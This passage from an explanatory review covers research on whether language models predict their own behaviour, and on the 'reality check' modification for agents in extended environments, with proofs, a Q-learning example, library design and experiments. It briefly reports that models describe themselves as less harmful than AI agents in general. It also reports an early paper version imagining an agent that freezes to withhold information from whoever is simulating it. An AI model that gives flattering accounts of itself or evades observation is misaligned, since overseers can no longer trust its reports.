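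*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this dispute, including a finding that models predict similar models better but have no further advantage in predicting themselves. It concludes that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that the experiments don't show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. This distinction may not matter much for an agent in an extended environment, because the agent can use a correct prediction of its hypothetical action regardless of how it made the prediction.

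Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether the advantage exists. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models without fine-tuning them, on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models hadn't trained on the target model's behaviour, so this control is weaker than Binder and colleagues'.

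Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict, without reasoning, which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did. This might be self-knowledge, or being asked for a prediction might have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, attention was more spread out when the model was predicting its choice, which fits the second explanation.

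Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that recent models made large errors in predicting their own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a small programming task would use a function from a list of built-ins, but it did so in only one of five attempts. Further training improved three smaller models' predictions, but didn't consistently make them better than other models at predicting themselves. On one task, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did. When Zeng and colleagues paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B on the same task, they did find an advantage in self-prediction.

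Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared 12 models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, for each school or university subject. They then calculated how well different predictions correlated with behaviour across such situations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

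| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

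Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Its predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because in some evaluations most of the variation that Blandfort and Pawar could measure reliably was specific to each model. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, since models reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models from leading laboratories were no better at predicting what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

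These results don't directly contradict Binder and colleagues' findings, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of behaviour across many situations, while Binder and colleagues asked about the response to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute a single response while it answers, but that no single computation contains its rate across many situations. Binder and colleagues' test is closer to most extended environments, where rewards depend on the agent's action after one particular history. As of October 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether models have any access to themselves that an outside observer lacks, according to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026).

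Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and found that the training changed that behaviour. A model could learn to describe accurately how it behaved before training, but be wrong about how it behaved afterwards. A learning agent has the same difficulty in Self Recognition, which rewards correct judgements about what the agent would do. The agent needs to reach a policy that its own answers describe correctly and that further training does not change, but its learning rule is not guaranteed to find one.

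## The reality check: changing what an agent would do in impossible histories

A designer can make an agent's behavior in other circumstances very simple instead of having the agent learn what it would do there. Alexander and colleagues propose one such modification, called the reality check. The modified agent acts as before in every history that is possible for it and repeats its first action in every other history.

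### How the check works

Let π be the original agent and π_RC the modified one. After the history x₁y₁…xₙ,

π_RC(x₁y₁…xₙ) = π(x₁y₁…xₙ) if the history is possible for π_RC, and π(⟨x₁⟩) otherwise.

Here π(⟨x₁⟩) is the agent's response to the first percept alone, so it stays the same however long the history gets. The agent checks whether a history is possible by comparing each action, from the start, with the one it would have taken at that point. One mismatch makes the history impossible, and no later action can undo this, so Alexander and colleagues describe the agent as freezing.

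Suppose π goes straight on over bare floor and around buttons, and consider the history

⟨(0, bare floor), straight on, (+1, button), straight on, (−1, button)⟩.

π would have taken the first action, but it would have gone around the button instead of taking the second. The original agent ignores this mismatch and goes around the next button, while the modified agent repeats its first action and goes straight on.

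The modified agent's program only compares actions, but Alexander and colleagues liken the agent to someone who suspects they are dreaming and asks, "How did I get here?" In the first version of the paper, they also imagine the agent concluding that it must be in a simulation and freezing to avoid giving information to whoever is running it.

They also mention a simpler variant, in which the programmer picks one action in advance and the agent repeats that action when it freezes. They prefer using the agent's own first action because it avoids an arbitrary choice, and because practical agents have to run in environments with different sets of actions.

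### What the check doesn't change

Alexander and colleagues prove five facts about the reality check (their Theorem 9), which hold for every agent π:

1. It makes no difference whether the agent compares the history with what π would have done or with what π_RC would have done.
2. Applying the reality check twice has the same effect as applying it once.
3. π and π_RC are traditionally equivalent.
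4. In any extended environment, π_RC always takes the action that π would take after the same history.
5. In any ordinary environment, π and π_RC have exactly the same interaction.

The first holds because π_RC agrees with π until a history contains an action that π would not have taken, and freezes only after that. The earliest such action is therefore also the first that π_RC would not have taken.

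The third claim follows from the first, because π_RC then acts as π does in every history that is possible for π. The last claim follows from the third, because no ordinary environment can distinguish between traditionally equivalent agents.

In an extended environment, even the first percept can depend on what the agent would do in an impossible history, so the two agents can end up with different histories. But π_RC never freezes in its actual history, because that history contains only actions it chose.

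This guarantee depends on the history recording the agent's own choices, which is always the case in the formal framework. In practice, an operator might override a robot's action, or a programmer might train an agent on records of another agent's behaviour. A reality-checked agent would then find an action in its history that it wouldn't have taken, and would actually freeze.

### A Q-learner in Ignore Rewards

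Alexander and colleagues conjecture that the reality check will probably help an intelligent agent that is not already self-reflective, in environments that depend on what it would do in histories that might be impossible for it. A frozen copy always does the same thing, so an intelligent agent can easily predict the rewards that depend on the copy and take advantage of this. In the first two versions of the paper, they conjectured more broadly that the check would improve the performance of most agents designed for ordinary environments, on a suitably weighted average across all extended environments.

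Their main example is a Q-learner in Ignore Rewards, where the agent gets +1 if it acts as a copy of itself would have acted had every reward so far been 0, and −1 otherwise. We can follow, turn by turn, a learner with two actions, a learning rate of 0.5, γ = 0, no random exploration, and starting values of 0.4 for action a and 0.3 for action b.

| Turn | Agent, no check | Copy | Reward | Agent with check | Copy | Reward |
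|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | +1 | a | a | +1 |
| 2 | a | b | −1 | a | b | −1 |
| 3 | b | b | +1 | b | a (frozen) | −1 |
| 4 | b | b | +1 | a | a (frozen) | +1 |
| 5 | b | a | −1 | a | a (frozen) | +1 |
| 6 | b | a | −1 | a | a (frozen) | +1 |
| 7 | a | a | +1 | a | a (frozen) | +1 |

After turn 1, the agent raises its value for a to 0.7. The copy trains on a reward of 0 instead, so its value for a falls to 0.2 and it prefers b at turn 2. Without the reality check, the copy keeps switching its preferred action. Whenever the agent settles on an action, the copy's value for that action halves each turn until it drops below its value for the other. The copy then switches, and the agent's reward for the action it settled on changes from +1 to −1.

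With the reality check, the copy also prefers b at turn 2, but the history it receives next shows that the agent took a. That history is impossible for the copy, so from then on it repeats its first action, a. The agent tries b at turn 3, gets −1, returns to a and earns +1 every turn after that.

Alexander and colleagues argue that this will almost certainly happen to a Q-learner eventually, because its actions depend on its rewards. From then on, the environment rewards one fixed action and punishes all others, a pattern that a Q-learner can easily learn. An exception is the Q-learner described earlier, whose values all start at 0 and which breaks ties in favour of a. Its copy always takes the same action as the agent, so the agent already earns the maximum and the reality check has no effect.

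In Incentivize Learning Rate, the copy has half the agent's learning rate and trains on the agent's real history. That history may be impossible for the slower copy. In the earlier example, the agent switched to b after a bad reward while the copy stayed with a. A reality-checked copy would repeat its first action from then on, and the agent would only have to learn which action that was.

Freezing has a slightly different effect in Reverse History. The copy's first percept is the agent's latest one, so a frozen copy repeats its response to that percept. In the formal version, the rewarded action can therefore change with the latest reward. Applying this rule is still much simpler than working out how the agent would act if its whole history had happened backwards.

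### Why it does nothing in Tempting Button

Alexander and colleagues don't list Tempting Button among the environments where they expect an improvement. The following argument, which isn't in their paper, uses their definitions to show that the reality check makes no difference there.

In a room without a button, the environment runs a copy on h′, the agent's history with a button in place of the last observation. That observation comes after all the actions in the history, so h′ is still possible for the agent, and

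π_RC(h′) = π(h′).

The environment therefore gives both agents the same reward after the same history and action. Both agents start with the same percept, so their interactions are identical on every turn. A deterministic learner that pushes every button will still do so after the reality check and still average −0.5.

The same argument applies to every environment whose hypothetical histories differ from the real one only in the latest observation. This includes Self Recognition, when its statements concern the agent's response to a different current observation, and Newcomblike decision processes, at least for deterministic agents. The reality check therefore doesn't solve the problem that Bell and colleagues found, where value-based learners can't converge to the best policy. Solving it would require changing what a learner does in a possible history, and the reality check never changes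 that.

### How to run an extended environment

In the formal definition, an extended environment evaluates the agent on entire histories, which is too slow for long runs. Alexander and colleagues' code library instead gives the environment an *agent class*, a program for making untrained copies of the agent. Each copy has its own memory and two main functions. *Act* takes an observation and returns an action, and *train* takes a transition and updates the memory.

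The code for Ignore Rewards makes one copy at the start and sends the agent the observation 0. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The environment calls the copy's act function on the observation 0.
3. The reward is +1 if the two actions match and −1 if they don't.
4. The environment trains the copy on the agent's action, but with a reward of 0.
5. The agent trains on the same transition with its real reward.

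The copy trains on the action the agent took, even if the copy would have taken a different one, so its history can become impossible. The environment can reuse this one copy for the whole run, whereas Reverse History has to train a new copy from scratch every turn, which makes it too slow for long tests.

The method assumes that the copy does what the agent would do. Alexander and colleagues therefore require the agent class to be *semi-deterministic*: two copies made in the same run of a program must act identically in that run if they have had the same training. An agent can still use random numbers if all the copies read them from a shared list generated in advance. An agent that writes to a file shared by all its copies wouldn't qualify, because running a copy could change what the real agent does next.

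Suppose an agent with two actions ignores its rewards and always prefers the same action, but picks an action at random on 10% of turns. It takes its preferred action 95% of the time. If the agent and its copy drew their random numbers separately, their actions would differ on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of turns, and the environment would penalize the agent for reacting to rewards when it hadn't.

Sharing random numbers can also change the problem an agent faces. The first version of the paper includes code for Newcomb's problem, in which a copy predicts whether the agent will take one box or both. Alexander and colleagues report that standard learners quickly learn to take one box. This happens because a semi-deterministic copy explores on exactly the same turns as the agent, so whenever the agent tries taking both boxes, the copy has predicted it and the opaque box is empty. Bell and colleagues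 proved that such learners can't converge to one-boxing when the predictor responds only to the agent's probabilities, because an agent that usually takes one box can then try taking both and find the opaque box full.

The library adds the reality check by wrapping one agent class in another. The wrapper holds a copy of the original agent and uses it to choose actions. When given a transition to train on, the wrapper checks whether the recorded action is the one it would have taken. If so, it trains its copy of the agent on the transition. If not, it ignores all further training and repeats its first action. When an extended environment copies a wrapped agent, it also copies the agent inside.

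The wrapper needs consistent random numbers too. If it drew new ones for each check, the agent in the example above would have a 9.5% chance per turn of disagreeing with its own real action, and would freeze in reality after about ten turns on average.

### Tests on 25 simple environments

In the first version, Alexander and colleagues tested seven agents with and without the reality check in 25 extended environments and their mirror images. Each agent ran in each environment for 100,000 steps with each of five random seeds. The 25 environments had equal weight. Because of the mirror images, a semi-deterministic agent that ignores its environment scores 0.

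| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 | −0.042 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 | +0.033 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 | +0.090 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 | +0.022 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 | +0.264 |

All four standard learners improved by several times the standard error of their scores. PPO gained the most, but started from a very low score. Alexander and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the algorithms, because they tested each with only one group of settings.

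The agent Simple takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation, or action 0 if there is none. It outscored all the standard learners, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to how simple their environments are. They say Simple can't learn enough to benefit from more predictable rewards. This explains why the reality check didn't raise its score, but not why the score fell by more than 13 times the standard error. The reality check must have reduced Simple's reward in some of these environments, but the totals don't show which ones.

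Alexander and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on their choice of environments. Someone could build a library in which agents do worse with the reality check.

### Tests with CartPole

To make the task harder, Alexander and colleagues combined extended environments with CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They describe this as a game with several joysticks that differ only in colour. Each turn, the agent decides which way to push and which joystick to use. The choice of joystick doesn't affect the cart, but the extended environment may penalise the agent for using the wrong one. When they combine CartPole with Ignore Rewards, the right joystick is the one the agent would have used if its rewards had all been 0.

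If the agent uses the right joystick, it receives CartPole's usual reward, r. If it uses the wrong one, it receives the smaller of r − 1 and −1. CartPole normally gives +1 per turn, so the wrong joystick changes this to −1. In a game that gave −3, it would change the reward to −4. The wrong joystick therefore always lowers the reward by at least 1 and never gives more than −1.

The reality check should make the right joystick easy to find. The copy trains on both parts of the agent's action, so once it would have pushed the cart differently or used a different joystick, it repeats its first action forever. The environment uses only the copy's choice of joystick, so the agent just has to keep using the joystick from that first action.

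Alexander and colleagues tested DQN and PPO, each with and without the reality check, in CartPole combined with either Ignore Rewards or Incentivize Learning Rate. They ran each agent for 10,000 CartPole episodes and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They plot average reward per episode during training and report that the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both environments, but they give no table of scores or statistical test.

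The curves combine two skills, balancing the pole and choosing the right joystick. An agent that keeps the pole up for 100 turns and uses the right joystick 75% of the time earns 75 − 25 = 50. An agent that keeps it up for only 50 turns but always uses the right joystick also earns 50. The reality check changes nothing in an ordinary environment, including CartPole alone, so any real improvement must come from what the copies do. But the curves don't show whether the agents gained by choosing joysticks better or balancing longer.

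The published code may also give agents little reason to balance the pole. When the pole falls, the code restarts CartPole at once without signaling to the agent that the episode has ended. Standard CartPole gives +1 on every turn, even the one on which the pole falls. If the experiments used the code as published, an agent lost no reward by dropping the pole, and its reward per turn depended only on the joystick. Alexander and colleagues suggest that mastering the combined game takes both the practical intelligence to play CartPole and the self-reflection to avoid penalties, but in that case an agent could get the highest reward per turn without learning to balance the pole.

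Both experiments support the conjecture in environments where it predicts an improvement. They don't show how often the reality check would help in other environments.

### Is the reality check a form of self-reflection?

Alexander and colleagues argue that checking a history in this way is inherently self-reflective. To do it perfectly, an agent must put itself in its earlier self's position and ask, "What would I hypothetically do in response to such-and-such history?"

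An agent with the reality check does ask something like this, but the answer never affects its real actions. In its real history, every action passes the check, and the agent does what the original agent would have done. If the original agent's choices didn't depend on its hypothetical actions, the modified agent's real choices don't either. The check changes an action only in an impossible history, where it makes the agent freeze.

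The modified agent also doesn't need to understand why it does better. In the Ignore Rewards example, the Q-learner learned that a earned +1 and b earned −1, as it would in an ordinary environment. It didn't learn that a copy existed or what the copy would do. The programmer made the copy's behaviour simple enough for the agent to succeed without knowing about the copy.

Alexander and Pedersen's wrapper labels observations with hypothetical actions, which gives an agent information about what it would do but doesn't directly change those actions. The reality check instead changes what the agent would do, without giving its learning algorithm any information about it.

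An agent that always takes the same action earns the maximum reward in Ignore Rewards, because its copy can only take that action too. The reality check gives a learning agent a similar advantage once its copy freezes on one action, while the agent itself can still learn in its real history. But the higher reward isn't evidence that the agent knows more about itself. If self-reflection means choosing actions by considering what one would do in other circumstances, the reality check can raise an agent's score without making its real choices more self-reflective.

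### Does it raise the overall score?

Alexander and colleagues are more cautious about whether the reality check increases Υ_ext, an agent's total reward across all suitable extended environments, with simpler environments weighted more. For any agent, they divide these environments into three types:

| Type | Which agent does better? | Effect of the reality check on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent with the reality check | Raises it |
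| 2 | The original agent | Lowers it |
| 3 | Neither | None |

The overall effect depends on whether type 1 or type 2 environments have more influence, given each environment's weight and the size of its reward difference. The paper names type 3 as the one that would lower the score, but this must be a slip, since both agents earn the same reward there.

Alexander and colleagues consider environments like Ignore Rewards natural, and know of no natural-seeming environment where the reality check would generally do harm. An environment could simulate the agent in impossible histories and punish it for seeming to freeze, but they call this example contrived. They think it plausible that, if natural environments have shorter programs, the reality check would usually raise the score of an intelligent agent that isn't already self-reflective.

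But an environment can punish freezing without being designed to. For example, a designer might want to know whether an agent would recover from a mistake it would never normally make. In the corridor example at the start of this section, the agent in the history goes straight over a button and hits the spikes. An environment could run a copy of the agent on this history and give +1 if it goes around the next button and −1 if it goes straight on. The original agent passes this test, but the modified agent fails because it notices that it would never have made the first mistake and so repeats its first action, hitting the spikes again.

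Very simple environments don't clearly favour the reality check either. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent would take action a after some impossible history, and another does the same for action b. Their programs are almost the same length. If the agent's first action is a but it would take b after this history, freezing gains 1 in the first environment and loses 1 in the second. With equal weights, the two cancel out. The reality check would raise the total score only if it gained more than it lost in other environments, especially those like Ignore Rewards, where the agent can learn to match a frozen copy.

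The result also depends on the choice of universal machine. The reality check would raise many agents' scores if the machine gave most of the weight to Ignore Rewards and similar environments, and lower them if it gave most of the weight to tests of recovery from mistakes. Alexander and colleagues' case for an improvement therefore relies on choosing a natural machine, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what makes a machine natural.
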